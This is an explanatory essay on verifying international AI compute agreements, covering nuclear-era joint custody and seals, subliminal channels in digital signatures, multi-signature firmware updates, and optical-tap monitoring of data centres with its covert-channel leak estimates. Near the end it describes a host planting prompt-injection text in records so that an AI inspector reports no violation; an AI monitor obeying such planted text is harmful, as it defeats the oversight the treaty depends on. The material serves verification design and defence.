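The simplest form of joint custody is a storeroom door with two locks, one for each state's key, so that neither side can take out a spare module and work on it alone. Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear weapons in this way when Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles from the late 1950s until 1963. Using a missile required a British officer's key to launch it and an American officer's key to arm the warhead.

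Locks are less useful on a rival's territory, because the host owns the building and has time between inspections to cut through a door or a wall. A seal does not stop a break-in either, but it leaves evidence of one. The traditional metal seal of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Staff record the random scratches inside the cap before they issue it, and check them against that record when an inspector brings it back.

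Each state should put its own seal on a module's cabinet and keep the record of the seal's markings at home. The inspector's seal would show whether the host had opened the cabinet, and the host's seal would show whether visiting inspectors had. However, the seals would not reveal anything one side had done to the module while alone with it before they were applied. Seals also vary in quality. Roger Johnston and his colleagues at Los Alamos tested many types and found that attackers could often defeat them quickly with simple tools.

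The IAEA also shares some cameras and instruments with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, and has similar arrangements with the joint inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil. Some plant operators share instruments with inspectors too. Sharing saves money and avoids arguments over two different readings of the same tank, but it does not prevent tampering. Because the agency has to be able to reach its own conclusions, it needs its own seals on the equipment and a way to check that nobody has altered the data on the way to its inspectors.

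### Seismic stations on a rival's territory

American researchers had to solve that data problem in a much more hostile setting. In the late 1970s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic stations can detect underground explosions, so each superpower would have wanted them on the other's territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on how both superpowers could trust the stations' data.

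An American station in the Soviet Union would have sent its readings over lines that the Soviets controlled, so Soviet engineers could have replaced the record of an explosion with a recording of a quiet day. Encryption would have prevented this, because they could not have written a convincing message without the key. But the Soviets could not have read the station's messages either, so they would not have known whether it was reporting earth tremors or spying.

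*The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes a compromise that negotiators apparently found unsatisfactory. The Soviets would record the encrypted messages, and at the end of each month the Americans would hand over that month's key. A station could have sent secrets for weeks before anyone noticed, and handing over keys more often would have made them harder to manage safely.

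Public-key cryptography, then only a few years old, offered a better answer. It uses a pair of keys, one to write messages and the other to read them, and nobody can practically work out the writing key from the reading key. The United States would seal the writing key inside the station and give the Soviets the reading key, which would let them read every message but not forge one.

RSA, the system that Adleman and Rivest had invented with Adi Shamir, can do this with simple arithmetic. Suppose the station's secret key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides know the number 33. To sign the reading 4, the station raises 4 to the 7th power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. The host raises 16 to the 3rd power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original reading. Anyone could break a key this small, so real ones use numbers hundreds of digits long.

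A forger could still send a random number and hope it decodes into something plausible, so messages need a pattern that the receiver expects. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which 48 bits of data come with 16 zeros, so a random number passes only once in 65,536 attempts. A real system would need a longer pattern, because a host with the reading key could test guesses privately and send only one that worked.

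The host could also read each message before passing it on and compare the readings with those from its own nearby seismometer. Both sides seemed to have what they needed.

### A message hidden in the signature

Simmons found a flaw in this kind of arrangement while looking at a plan for counting missiles. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the United States wanted to move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos without the Soviets ever knowing which silos were occupied. A sealed unit in each silo would report whether a missile was there, and a Soviet-built cryptographic module would authenticate the report, so the Soviets could count the missiles without locating them.

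Simmons realised that the Soviets could design their module to hide extra information in the authentication code. Ten bits could identify one silo out of 1,000. The NSA reportedly agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the plan, apparently because of its cost.

Some details are doubtful. Simmons published his account about 20 years later, and a reader of the blog doubted its assumption that the SALT II arms treaty had required cuts in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the newer MX. But the flaw is well established, because Simmons also published the mathematics. He called the hidden route a subliminal channel.

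In the simplest case, every message has two valid signatures. The host checks whichever arrives and finds nothing wrong. The inspector knows that one means 0 and the other means 1, so each message carries an extra bit.

Many signature schemes have far more than two valid signatures for each message, because they use a fresh random number every time. Simmons showed how to hide a message in that number, using a scheme by the cryptographer Taher Elgamal. Suppose the station's secret key is 3. The public values are the prime number 23, the base 5, and 10, which is the remainder when 5^3 is divided by 23. The station wants to report a reading of 10 while secretly sending the number 7:

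1. It should pick a random number *r*, but it uses *r* = 7.
2. It divides 5^7 by 23 and keeps the remainder, *x* = 17.
3. It finds a number *y* for which 3*x* + *ry* leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 22. The answer is *y* = 13.
4. It sends the reading 10 with the signature (17, 13).

The host checks that 10^17 × 17^13 and 5^10 leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 9, so the signature is valid. The inspector, who knows the secret key, can solve the equation in step 3 for *r* and get 7. The host cannot do this with keys of realistic size, and *r* looks no different from a number chosen at random.

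Signatures in common use can carry a couple of hundred hidden bits this way, which is more than enough for a 128-bit encryption key. A spy who does not know the signing key can still use a slower method. The module tries random numbers until the first ten bits of the signature match the ten bits being sent, which takes about 1,000 attempts. A trojan in a verification module could use either method to leak the host's secrets.

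### Closing the channel

One remedy is to let the host influence the random number. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the host country act as an "active warden", which changes messages as well as reading them. In his signature scheme, the station picks a number and sends the host an encrypted copy, so it cannot change the number later. The host replies with another random number. The station must sign using the product of the two, then reveal its original number so the host can check that it did. The station can no longer choose the product, and the host cannot forge a signature.

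Desmedt acknowledged that a station could still send a signal by stopping halfway through, though the host would notice. It could also hide information in the timing of its messages, which the host could counter by storing them and forwarding them on a fixed schedule.

A scheme with only one valid signature for each message would be simpler. RSA can work this way if the two sides fix every detail of the message format. Such a scheme seems the better choice for a verification module because the designer has no random number to misuse and the host only needs to check the signature.

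If the United States knew the station's secret key, it could forge a record of a Soviet test, and the Soviets could dismiss a genuine record as an American forgery. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed linking two or more authentication channels, with each party contributing one. Each party has to trust only its own channel, and a forgery would go undetected only if every party took part in it. An outside arbiter could therefore rely on the record to settle a dispute.

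Simmons concluded that a complete technical solution existed, but it protected only the data, because he assumed that the measuring equipment had not been rigged. A hidden switch in the seismometer could have produced false readings with valid signatures.

Later monitoring systems used similar methods. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, also from Sandia, recommended public-key authentication for the treaty's monitoring stations. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) described a warhead-monitoring "Red Box" that signs data and sends it to the host, which reviews it before forwarding it to the inspector. A verification module could do the same, as long as the host can understand what it is reviewing. For instance, if the module reports a hash of some traffic, the host can compute that hash from its own copy of the traffic.

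### Two signatures for one update

Signatures can also control what goes into a module. In an ordinary AI chip, the vendor alone signs the firmware. A jointly controlled module would hold one public key from each state and require a signature from both:

1. Engineers in each country compile the agreed source code separately and check that they get the same program.
2. Each state signs the program's hash with a private key that never leaves its territory.
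3. The module checks both signatures, and checks that the new version is not older than the current one.
4. It installs the program only if all the checks succeed.

The United States would need China's signature to add a spying function. Each state must compile the code separately before signing it, because a key doesn't protect a state that signs whatever its rival sends.

The same rule could cover a command to shut down a chip. This would protect the host from sabotage, but the command would be useless as a punishment because the host could refuse to sign it.

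**Secret sharing** divides one key among several people, so that no single person can use or lose it. In Shamir's 1979 method, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret. One point alone reveals nothing, since lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require three holders instead of two, the method uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

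A shared key is vulnerable when it is used, because the holders have to combine their shares on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy the key.

**A threshold signature** avoids this because nobody assembles the key. In the RSA example, the secret key 7 could be split into 3 and 4. One holder raises the reading 4 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 31. The other raises it to the 4th power and gets a remainder of 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, the same signature as before, although neither holder knew the whole key.

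For two states, two ordinary signatures would probably be better than a threshold signature. They are easier to check, they show who approved what, and each state can create its key alone. Threshold signatures are more useful for dividing one state's key among several of its agencies, or for a larger group whose members may change.

If one official generates a shared key and hands out the shares, that official could keep a copy of the whole key. The holders can instead each create their own share and combine only the public parts, ideally in front of witnesses from both sides.

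The organisation that manages the master key for the internet's address system holds such a ceremony several times a year, with trusted volunteers from different countries. At least three of the seven volunteers who hold credentials for a site must attend before staff can use the key, and anyone can watch online. In February 2020 a ceremony was delayed because a safe would not open.

A treaty ceremony would also have to cover the step where a factory installs the two public keys in the modules. If someone replaced China's public key with a second American one, the module would still require two signatures, but the United States could supply both.

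### How many signatures should an action need?

Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder but also makes it more likely that nothing gets approved. Suppose that each key holder consents to a reasonable request with probability 0.9, that a thief steals each key with probability 0.01, and that all these events are independent.

With two holders who must both sign, the chance of approval is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With three holders, any two of whom are enough, it is the chance that exactly two consent plus the chance that all three do:

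3 × 0.9^2 × 0.1 + 0.9^3 = 0.972

The same calculation with 0.01 gives the chance that a thief gets enough keys.

| Signatures required | Chance that a reasonable request succeeds | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 90% | 0.01 |
| Two of two | 81% | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | About 0.0003 |
| Three of three | 72.9% | 0.000001 |

Two of three looks like the best compromise. It is more reliable than a single holder and still about 30 times safer against theft.

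But the keys may not be independent. If every holder used the same brand of key-storage device, and there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief had a way into all of them, that risk alone would be ten times the figure for two of two. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit even though several people had to approve the transfer. The thieves had tampered with the web page that showed the transfer to the signers, so the signers approved something different from what they saw. The FBI blamed North Korea.

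The key holders' decisions to consent are not independent either. Washington and Beijing would be most likely to refuse each other's requests in a crisis, when an update might be most urgent. If the third holder were a close American ally, a two-of-three rule would let Washington outvote Beijing on every decision. The rule suits two rivals only if both trust the third holder or if the decision cannot harm the state that loses the vote.

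### What happens when the holders disagree?

Aarne and Petrie consider how states could update the rules of FlexHEG devices, whose guarantee processors can block an AI chip. In their basic version, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign each update. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Any approver can veto a rule that would favour its rivals, but the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be.

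The alternative is to require *k* votes out of *n* for an update. A large enough majority could then pass a rule that slowed down the type of chip one country mainly used. A state can block such a rule by itself only if it controls at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, which seems right for the United States and China.

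A veto over updates becomes dangerous when permissions expire. In this design, each update expires so that nobody can keep using old rules, and a chip locks down if no new update arrives. A state could therefore stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If it had secretly found a way around the device on its own chips, only those chips would keep running.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version while talks continue. That helps a larger group, but with only two approvers a majority is both of them, and either could still cause a lockdown. The remaining options all involve some risk:

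| If the United States and China cannot agree on an update | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The chips lock down | Nobody can keep using outdated rules | Either state can stop the other's data centres |
| Either state can extend the current version | Neither can stop the other's chips | One state agrees to stricter rules in public and secretly extends the old ones for itself |
| The current version never expires | There is no deadline to exploit | Known security flaws may stay unrepaired |
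| The chips fall back to a basic set of rules | Some work can continue | Leading AI research may have to stop |

The secret extension would be hard to discover, because the chips that received it could not detect that a newer update existed. Chips could attest to the version they are running, but a state could claim that some chips had been lost and keep them in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research, and both states would have to trust that device too.

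The fallback ruleset is the most attractive of these ideas. It could always allow any computation on small groups of chips, and uses the states had already approved, such as running a model they had found to be safe. Disagreement would still hurt the states, but it would not shut down hospitals or banks that depend on AI. Aarne and Petrie consider the ruleset too difficult for early devices, though, and doubt that major states would accept being shut out of leading AI research indefinitely.

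Expiring licences for individual chips raise a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence signed by any one of several major states could be enough, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. China could then keep its own data centres running whatever the United States did, so the licences could not enforce a treaty against either country, though they might still keep chips from smugglers or terrorists.

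Petrie and colleagues mention that devices could also require several states to approve each large training run. A deadlock would then block new runs but leave existing AI systems working, which is a much smaller threat than a general lockdown. However, a state behind in AI would have a reason to refuse every request from the leader.

Many of these difficulties disappear if the module can only report and cannot block anything. When an update fails, the inspector may lose some confidence in the reports, but the host's chips keep working. Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than ones enforced by chips. If one state broke a verification-based agreement, the other could respond at once, without first freeing its own chips.

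### The circuit that checks the signatures

Shared keys control only actions that go through the signature check. The check's result is a single yes or no, so a trojan like A2, which changes a single bit, could make the device accept an update that only one state had signed. A designer could also include an undocumented third key or a repair mode that skips the check.

Some attacks would not need to fake an approval. A device that enforces expiry dates needs a clock. If a trojan moved the clock forward by a year, every licence would expire and the chip would stop without anyone signing a shutdown order. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that built the licence mechanism could use deliberate flaws to restrict the other bloc's chips.

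Joint custody does not protect against a trojan that was in the module before the locks and seals were added. Inspectors could delayer sample modules to confirm that they contain the two agreed public keys, and the signature-checking circuit is small enough to examine closely. But they would also have to rule out any other route by which a command could reach the AI chip, including routes that begin outside that circuit.

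## Can each state use its own hardware and check the other's results?

A state that cannot rule out a trojan in its rival's device could try to make any trojan useless. Each state would rely only on hardware that it trusts and its rival does not, called unilaterally trusted hardware. It would also check everything that the rival's hardware sends out. This works best when a result has one correct value that both sides can calculate. Both states would still have to trust some of the same things, such as the cables and rooms that connect their devices.

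### Host hardware with the inspector's firmware

One recent design for a warhead information barrier divides the work between the two states. It builds on TRIS, the American system from around 2000, which had a "red" side that processed secret measurements and a "black" side that communicated only the harmless result. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, keep this separation but let both states supply parts:

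- The host supplies the hardware of the red side.
- The inspector supplies the firmware that runs on that hardware.
- Each state supplies its own black side, and both black sides receive the result.

The host benefits because only its own hardware handles the secret data, so the inspector has nowhere to hide a transmitter. The inspector gets to write the program that evaluates the warhead. It also builds the display, so the host cannot change the result shown there.

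The host still has to read the firmware, since a malicious program could hide a secret in the result or in the time it takes to appear. The inspector still has to worry that a trojan in the host's hardware will change the result.

If the inspector writes the firmware after the host has built the hardware, the host cannot design a trojan around the firmware's details. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* makes a similar argument for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. But it notes that the input and output connections stay in fixed places. If a one-bit result always leaves through the same connection, a trojan there could change it without recognising anything else in the program.

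### Two processors, or an enclosure from the rival

Aarne and Petrie suggest duplicating the processor in a FlexHEG device if rival blocs cannot agree on one. Everything would pass through two chips with the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. An American processor could then send a false report only if the Chinese one sent the same report. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device, as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might be acceptable, for example if security added 10 percent to the cost of an AI chip instead of 5 percent.

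Both blocs would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with an enclosure, or with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. An enclosure would make later tampering hard, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw in the original circuit. However, a circuit that only compares two data streams can be small enough for both sides to examine closely.

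The lockdown is a bigger problem because a trojan in either processor could stop the AI chip by producing a wrong output. Adding the second processor prevents false reports but creates another way to sabotage the chip. Duplicate processors therefore make more sense in a module that can only report.

In their other variant, each bloc builds secure enclosures for the other's chips. The United States, for example, would make the enclosures for chips in China. Each builder would have good reason to build them well, because it would want its rival to be unable to open them. It might leave itself a secret way in, but the host could keep the builder's agents away from the chips.

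Aarne and Petrie reject this second variant for the guarantee processor because the bloc that built it could use a flaw in the licensing mechanism against the other bloc's chips. Keeping the builder out of the data centre would not help much if an ordinary-looking message could trigger the flaw.

### The argument against seeking mutually trusted chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to make complex processors that rival states can both trust. He cites trojans made by changing a chip's doping, and three decades of warhead research that he believes succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Securing the main processor would also not be enough, because a device that monitors optical cables needs a sophisticated signal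 processor just to turn light into bits.

Under Cankaya's rule, a state should never trust a digital chip unless it was fabricated and assembled in that state. The United States, for example, could not rely on a chip from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The rule is more realistic for small, slow chips than for AI chips, so Cankaya gives the trusted parts as little to do as possible.

He also wants states to be able to add the system to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The draft is meant more to help readers find mistakes than to present a finished design, and it lists many unanswered questions.

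### Following one message past the taps

Suppose that China is the host, the United States is the inspector, and an AI system in a Chinese data centre has just answered a user's question. In Cankaya's design, the answer can leave the monitored servers only through an optical fibre with an American network tap:

1. An optical splitter copies the light in the fibre. One copy continues towards the user and another goes to the tap.
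2. The tap collects a group of data packets and computes their hash. It does not add the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message.
3. The tap sends out the hash through another splitter, which gives China a copy. China computes the hash from its own record of the traffic and compares the two.
4. A Chinese gateway turns the tap's light signal into an electrical one, then sends it on with its own laser at fixed or random times. Any secret that the tap had hidden in the colour or timing of its light is lost.
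5. A further splitter returns a copy of the gateway's signal to the tap, which checks that China has not changed the hash.
6. Both states store the hash and note when it arrived.

If the tap put Chinese secrets in place of the hash, China would notice in step 3, because the hash has only one correct value. If the gateway replaced the hash to hide a violation, the United States would notice in step 5. Neither state has to trust the other's processor. A careful host would make its gateway hold back each hash until the comparison in step 3 was complete.

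China could still cut the cable beyond the last splitter or drop some of the hashes there. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign summaries of everything they have sent, so that gaps would be obvious. These signatures would have to exclude any subliminal channel.

The inspector also needs to send questions into the data centre without getting any secrets back. Cankaya would use a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a light sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling back towards the inspector, and the host can use splitters to check that none gets through.

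### Secrets in packet headers and guessable hashes

A host might try to smuggle out the results of forbidden work in parts of a packet other than the message. For instance, each internet connection uses a port number, which the computer that opens the connection can usually choose. Switching between two ports can convey one bit per connection. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, a thousand connections a second could send about 10 megabytes a day this way.

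The paper's remedy is another active warden, this one overwriting these free choices with random numbers. The two states generate the numbers jointly, just as they could choose a constant for a shared design. Both states use splitters to check that the warden inserted the agreed numbers. The warden also standardizes the timing and order of packets.

Hashes can also leak the host's data. Nobody can reverse a good hash, but an inspector can guess the original message and check whether its hash matches. AI systems produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the inspector could hash all 200,000 tokens and use the resulting table to read the whole conversation.

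Longer messages are much harder to guess. The paper considers a specialised chip that can compute 200 trillion hashes a second, or about 5.2 × 10^20 in a month. If roughly 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow any other, that is enough to guess almost seven tokens. Ten tokens would have 10^30 possibilities, which the same chip would need about 160 million years to try. The paper therefore recommends at least ten tokens per message, or hashing around 100 packets together.

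### Repeating a computation without revealing the expected answer

The hashes commit the host to a record of what data left the servers, but they don't show which AI model produced that data or whether the work was allowed. The inspector therefore picks hashes at random, perhaps months later, and the host has to hand over the data behind them. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

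The host has to store the data until then. The fingerprinting proposal estimates this at about 1,260 petabytes a year in an extreme case, with 100,000 AI chips working at full speed and very wasteful formatting. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

Cankaya proposes running the checks in a sealed room inside the host's data centre, so that the secret data never leaves. The room would contain at least three small groups of computers: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one from a third party. Splitters would give every group the same data. Each group would repeat the declared computation and check whether it complies with the treaty, and the result would leave the room only if all the groups agreed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that this kind of replicated computing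 needs only one honest provider among several.

But repeating the work of a large AI model takes powerful chips, and a state may have no powerful chip that it trusts. Cankaya's answer is to pair a simple trusted computer, the "instructor", with an untrusted AI chip, the "executor". It works like this:

1. The host declares that an approved model received a certain question and produced a certain set of internal values.
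2. The instructor gives the executor the model and the question, but not the declared values.
3. The executor runs the model and returns the values it gets.
4. The instructor compares them with the declared ones.

A trojan in the executor could copy back the declared values instead of running the model if it had access to them. Without them, it would have to run the model or correctly guess a very long string of numbers. The instructor only manages the data and compares two sets of numbers, so engineers may be able to prove mathematically that its circuit is correct.

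However, the host supplies the inputs, and it might hide the expected answer in them. AI systems often use a random-looking number, called a seed, when they choose the next word. A Chinese host could encode a short message in the seed for a trojan in a Chinese-designed executor to act on. The United States could reduce this risk by helping to choose the seeds in advance or by using an American executor. Cankaya says the executor can be a different type of chip from the original, provided the host has recorded exactly how the original did its arithmetic.

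As a fallback, Cankaya also suggests that the host could produce zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of its records, which would remove the need for the inspector's computers in the room. He cites an experiment in which one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, ten such chips could produce more than 1,000 proofs a day. Proving a sample of an AI system's answers therefore looks more practical than proving a whole training run. However, leading models are much larger than the one tested, and current proofs do not reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly.

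### The inspector's machines in the host's room

Shavit proposed a separate cluster for checking in 2023, before Cankaya's draft. It would be a neutral cluster that both sides trusted, and it would report only whether the host had "passed" or "failed". A third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. Shavit did not explain in detail how rivals would come to trust its chips.

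In the version that Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, the inspector supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The host controls the room around them and can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, allow only approved cables, watch what appears on the screens and search the operators when they leave. Bribery could defeat some of these measures, but Baker and colleagues note that the host already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

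| Design | What the host relies on | What the inspector relies on | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split warhead barrier | Its own hardware around the secret data | Its own firmware and display | A trojan in the host's hardware could change the result |
| Duplicate processors | Its own processor | Its own processor | Both must trust the comparison, and either processor can force a mismatch |
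| Cankaya's system | Its own gateway, computers and recomputed hashes | Its own taps and computers | Both must trust the optical parts and the physical security |
| Trusted cluster | Its control of the room and of what leaves it | Its own machines and operators | A small leak could expose the host's secrets |

A trusted cluster is simpler than Cankaya's room because it needs only one set of computers. But the host then has no second computer to confirm that a result is honest, so it depends almost entirely on containment. Baker and colleagues point out that the host could partly make up for this. If it knows which tests will run, it may be able to predict some of the output and look for anything unexpected in what leaves the room.

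Baker and colleagues' trusted clusters would be separate from the data centre, so the host would have to send its secret models and data to them. Cankaya would prefer to avoid this transfer, but putting a checking room in every data centre would create more places where the inspector's devices could leak secrets. A few well-guarded clusters may be easier for the host to protect, if the two states can agree on a safe way to move the data.

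The inspector may also want to repeat a computation on the same type of chip that the host used, which could bring the host's trojans into the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest having the host convert its program to run on the inspector's chips, or imitating the host's chip in software. One expert they interviewed estimated that imitation would take about 10,000 times as much computing as the original. With similar computing power, one second of the original work would then take nearly three hours to repeat.

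### When both sides have the same flaw

Cross-checking works only if the devices do not fail in the same way. American and Chinese chips could contain circuit blocks from the same supplier, and engineers in both countries might use the same open-source software. If the United States knew about a flaw in a shared component, it might be able to take over both its own device and the Chinese device meant to check it. Cankaya therefore wants independently sourced parts and as little shared code as possible.

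This is easier for hashes than for judgements. Two teams can write completely different programs that compute the same hash. But some treaty rules would require judging what an AI system was used for, such as whether its answers helped with a cyberattack. Cankaya suggests that other AI systems could read the records and decide.

Two states using different AI inspectors could get different results even if neither cheated. If both used the same inspector, a single trick might mislead both copies. For example, a host could plant text in its records that tells the inspector to report no violation, which is called prompt injection. States would do better to start with rules that have clear answers, such as a list of approved models.

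### Honest mismatches and deliberate faults

Two honest AI chips can get slightly different results from the same calculation because they round numbers and may add them in a different order. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A large AI model adds so many numbers that these differences can occasionally change the next word it produces.

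The inspector could tolerate small differences, but a dishonest host could then use them to hide information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that the host could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. A cluster of 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then send out 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte AI model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the host controls every answer the cluster produces.

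The better remedy is to repeat the calculation exactly. The host would record the type of chip, the model, the software, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together normally changes from moment to moment. Cankaya built software that reproduced the rounding for a small model, but he had not made it efficient.

Even then, a stray particle or a software bug could cause a mismatch, and the inspector cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether someone cheated. The treaty may soon collapse if the inspector treats every mismatch as a violation, but the host can cheat and blame the equipment if the inspector dismisses them all as accidents. Cankaya wants the two states to measure the normal error rate first and agree on how an investigation would proceed, but he does not specify the procedure.

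The inspector could misuse errors as well. Suppose an American computer in the sealed room has access to a Chinese secret. It could leak one bit of the secret by giving a correct result for 0 and a deliberately wrong one for 1. If it gave the wrong result, the computers would disagree and no result would leave the room, but the United States could infer from the missing result that the bit was 1. Cankaya proposes a limit on how many such faults the host will accept.

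The limit would have to be strict, because a deliberately timed fault can reveal more than one bit. A device that fails once in 1,000 checks can convey about 10 bits through which check fails. At that rate, it could leak a 256-bit key with 26 faults. Releasing only one combined result a day would limit the leak to one bit a day.

Hosts can also send data by faking hardware faults. The fingerprinting proposal estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. If the host could choose where each failure interrupted an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, it could send around 1,000 bits a day, which is negligible compared with what inexact rounding could allow.

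### Getting around the taps

The taps are useless if the host can send data past them. Servers give off radio waves, sound and heat and affect the electricity supply, so a host could try to use any of these to communicate with its machines. Cankaya recommends jamming radio signals and filtering power lines. He thinks it is much more realistic to keep hidden communication below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate it.

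At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the channel could still carry more than 10 megabytes a day, enough for several long books, so a host could use it to get a valuable piece of research or the plan for a cyberattack out of the data centre. Taps at the boundary do not stop the host from doing forbidden work inside, so the inspector would also need to check how busy the chips were, for instance by tapping some of the internal connections.

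The limit must be far stricter in the sealed room, where the inspector's computers handle the host's secrets and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might need only three racks of equipment, so it should be feasible to guard closely.

A commenter on the draft disputed the claim that states would not need mutually trusted chips. The commenter argued that states would at least need a trustworthy way to track chips, because a government and its companies could build a data centre that the inspector did not know about. The author accepted the point but considered it outside the draft's scope and more a political problem than a technical one.

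### Parts that both states still have to trust

Cankaya's system requires states to trust optical parts and guards instead of chips. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres with their cores fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. A splitter contains no logic, so the main concern is whether someone has added something to it. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to remove, so either state could take one to a laboratory at short notice.

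This is an improvement, since a piece of glass is much easier to check than a chip with a million transistors. But the two states would have to agree on who installs the parts, supplies the electricity and guards the building, and Cankaya leaves all three questions open. He also does not know what alarm both sides could trust if their devices disagreed. An attacker could also rehearse on copies of the equipment, although a single failed attempt on the real system might expose the attacker.

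### What engineers have built so far

Researchers have built several of the pieces this would require, usually for other purposes. Cankaya describes TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" rechecks the work of an untrusted processor before any result leaves the system. Its designers built a prototype of the sentry on an FPGA from only 3,543 lines of circuit code. But they assumed that everyone trusted the sentry, and rival states might not.

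SAFER PATH, another project, spreads a program across several untrusted processors in case some contain trojans. The idea depends on using different kinds of processor, but the prototype had 30 identical ones on a single chip, so it did not test whether different designs would avoid the same flaw.

Researchers at Rice University in Texas have built an active warden from a programmable network switch. But the version in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which does not require both sides to trust the warden, had only run as a computer simulation. The simulation processed 39 million bits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for one typical data centre cable. Dedicated hardware should be much faster, and according to the paper, a small team should be able to build a demonstration device in a few months.

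One device has been demonstrated, but much work remains before such devices could protect a data centre against a rival state. Every copy a splitter makes leaves less light for the original signal, so the engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether splitters can work reliably on the fastest cables inside AI data centres. If splitters cannot, the taps may have to stay at the edge of the data centre, where they reveal less about what the chips are doing.
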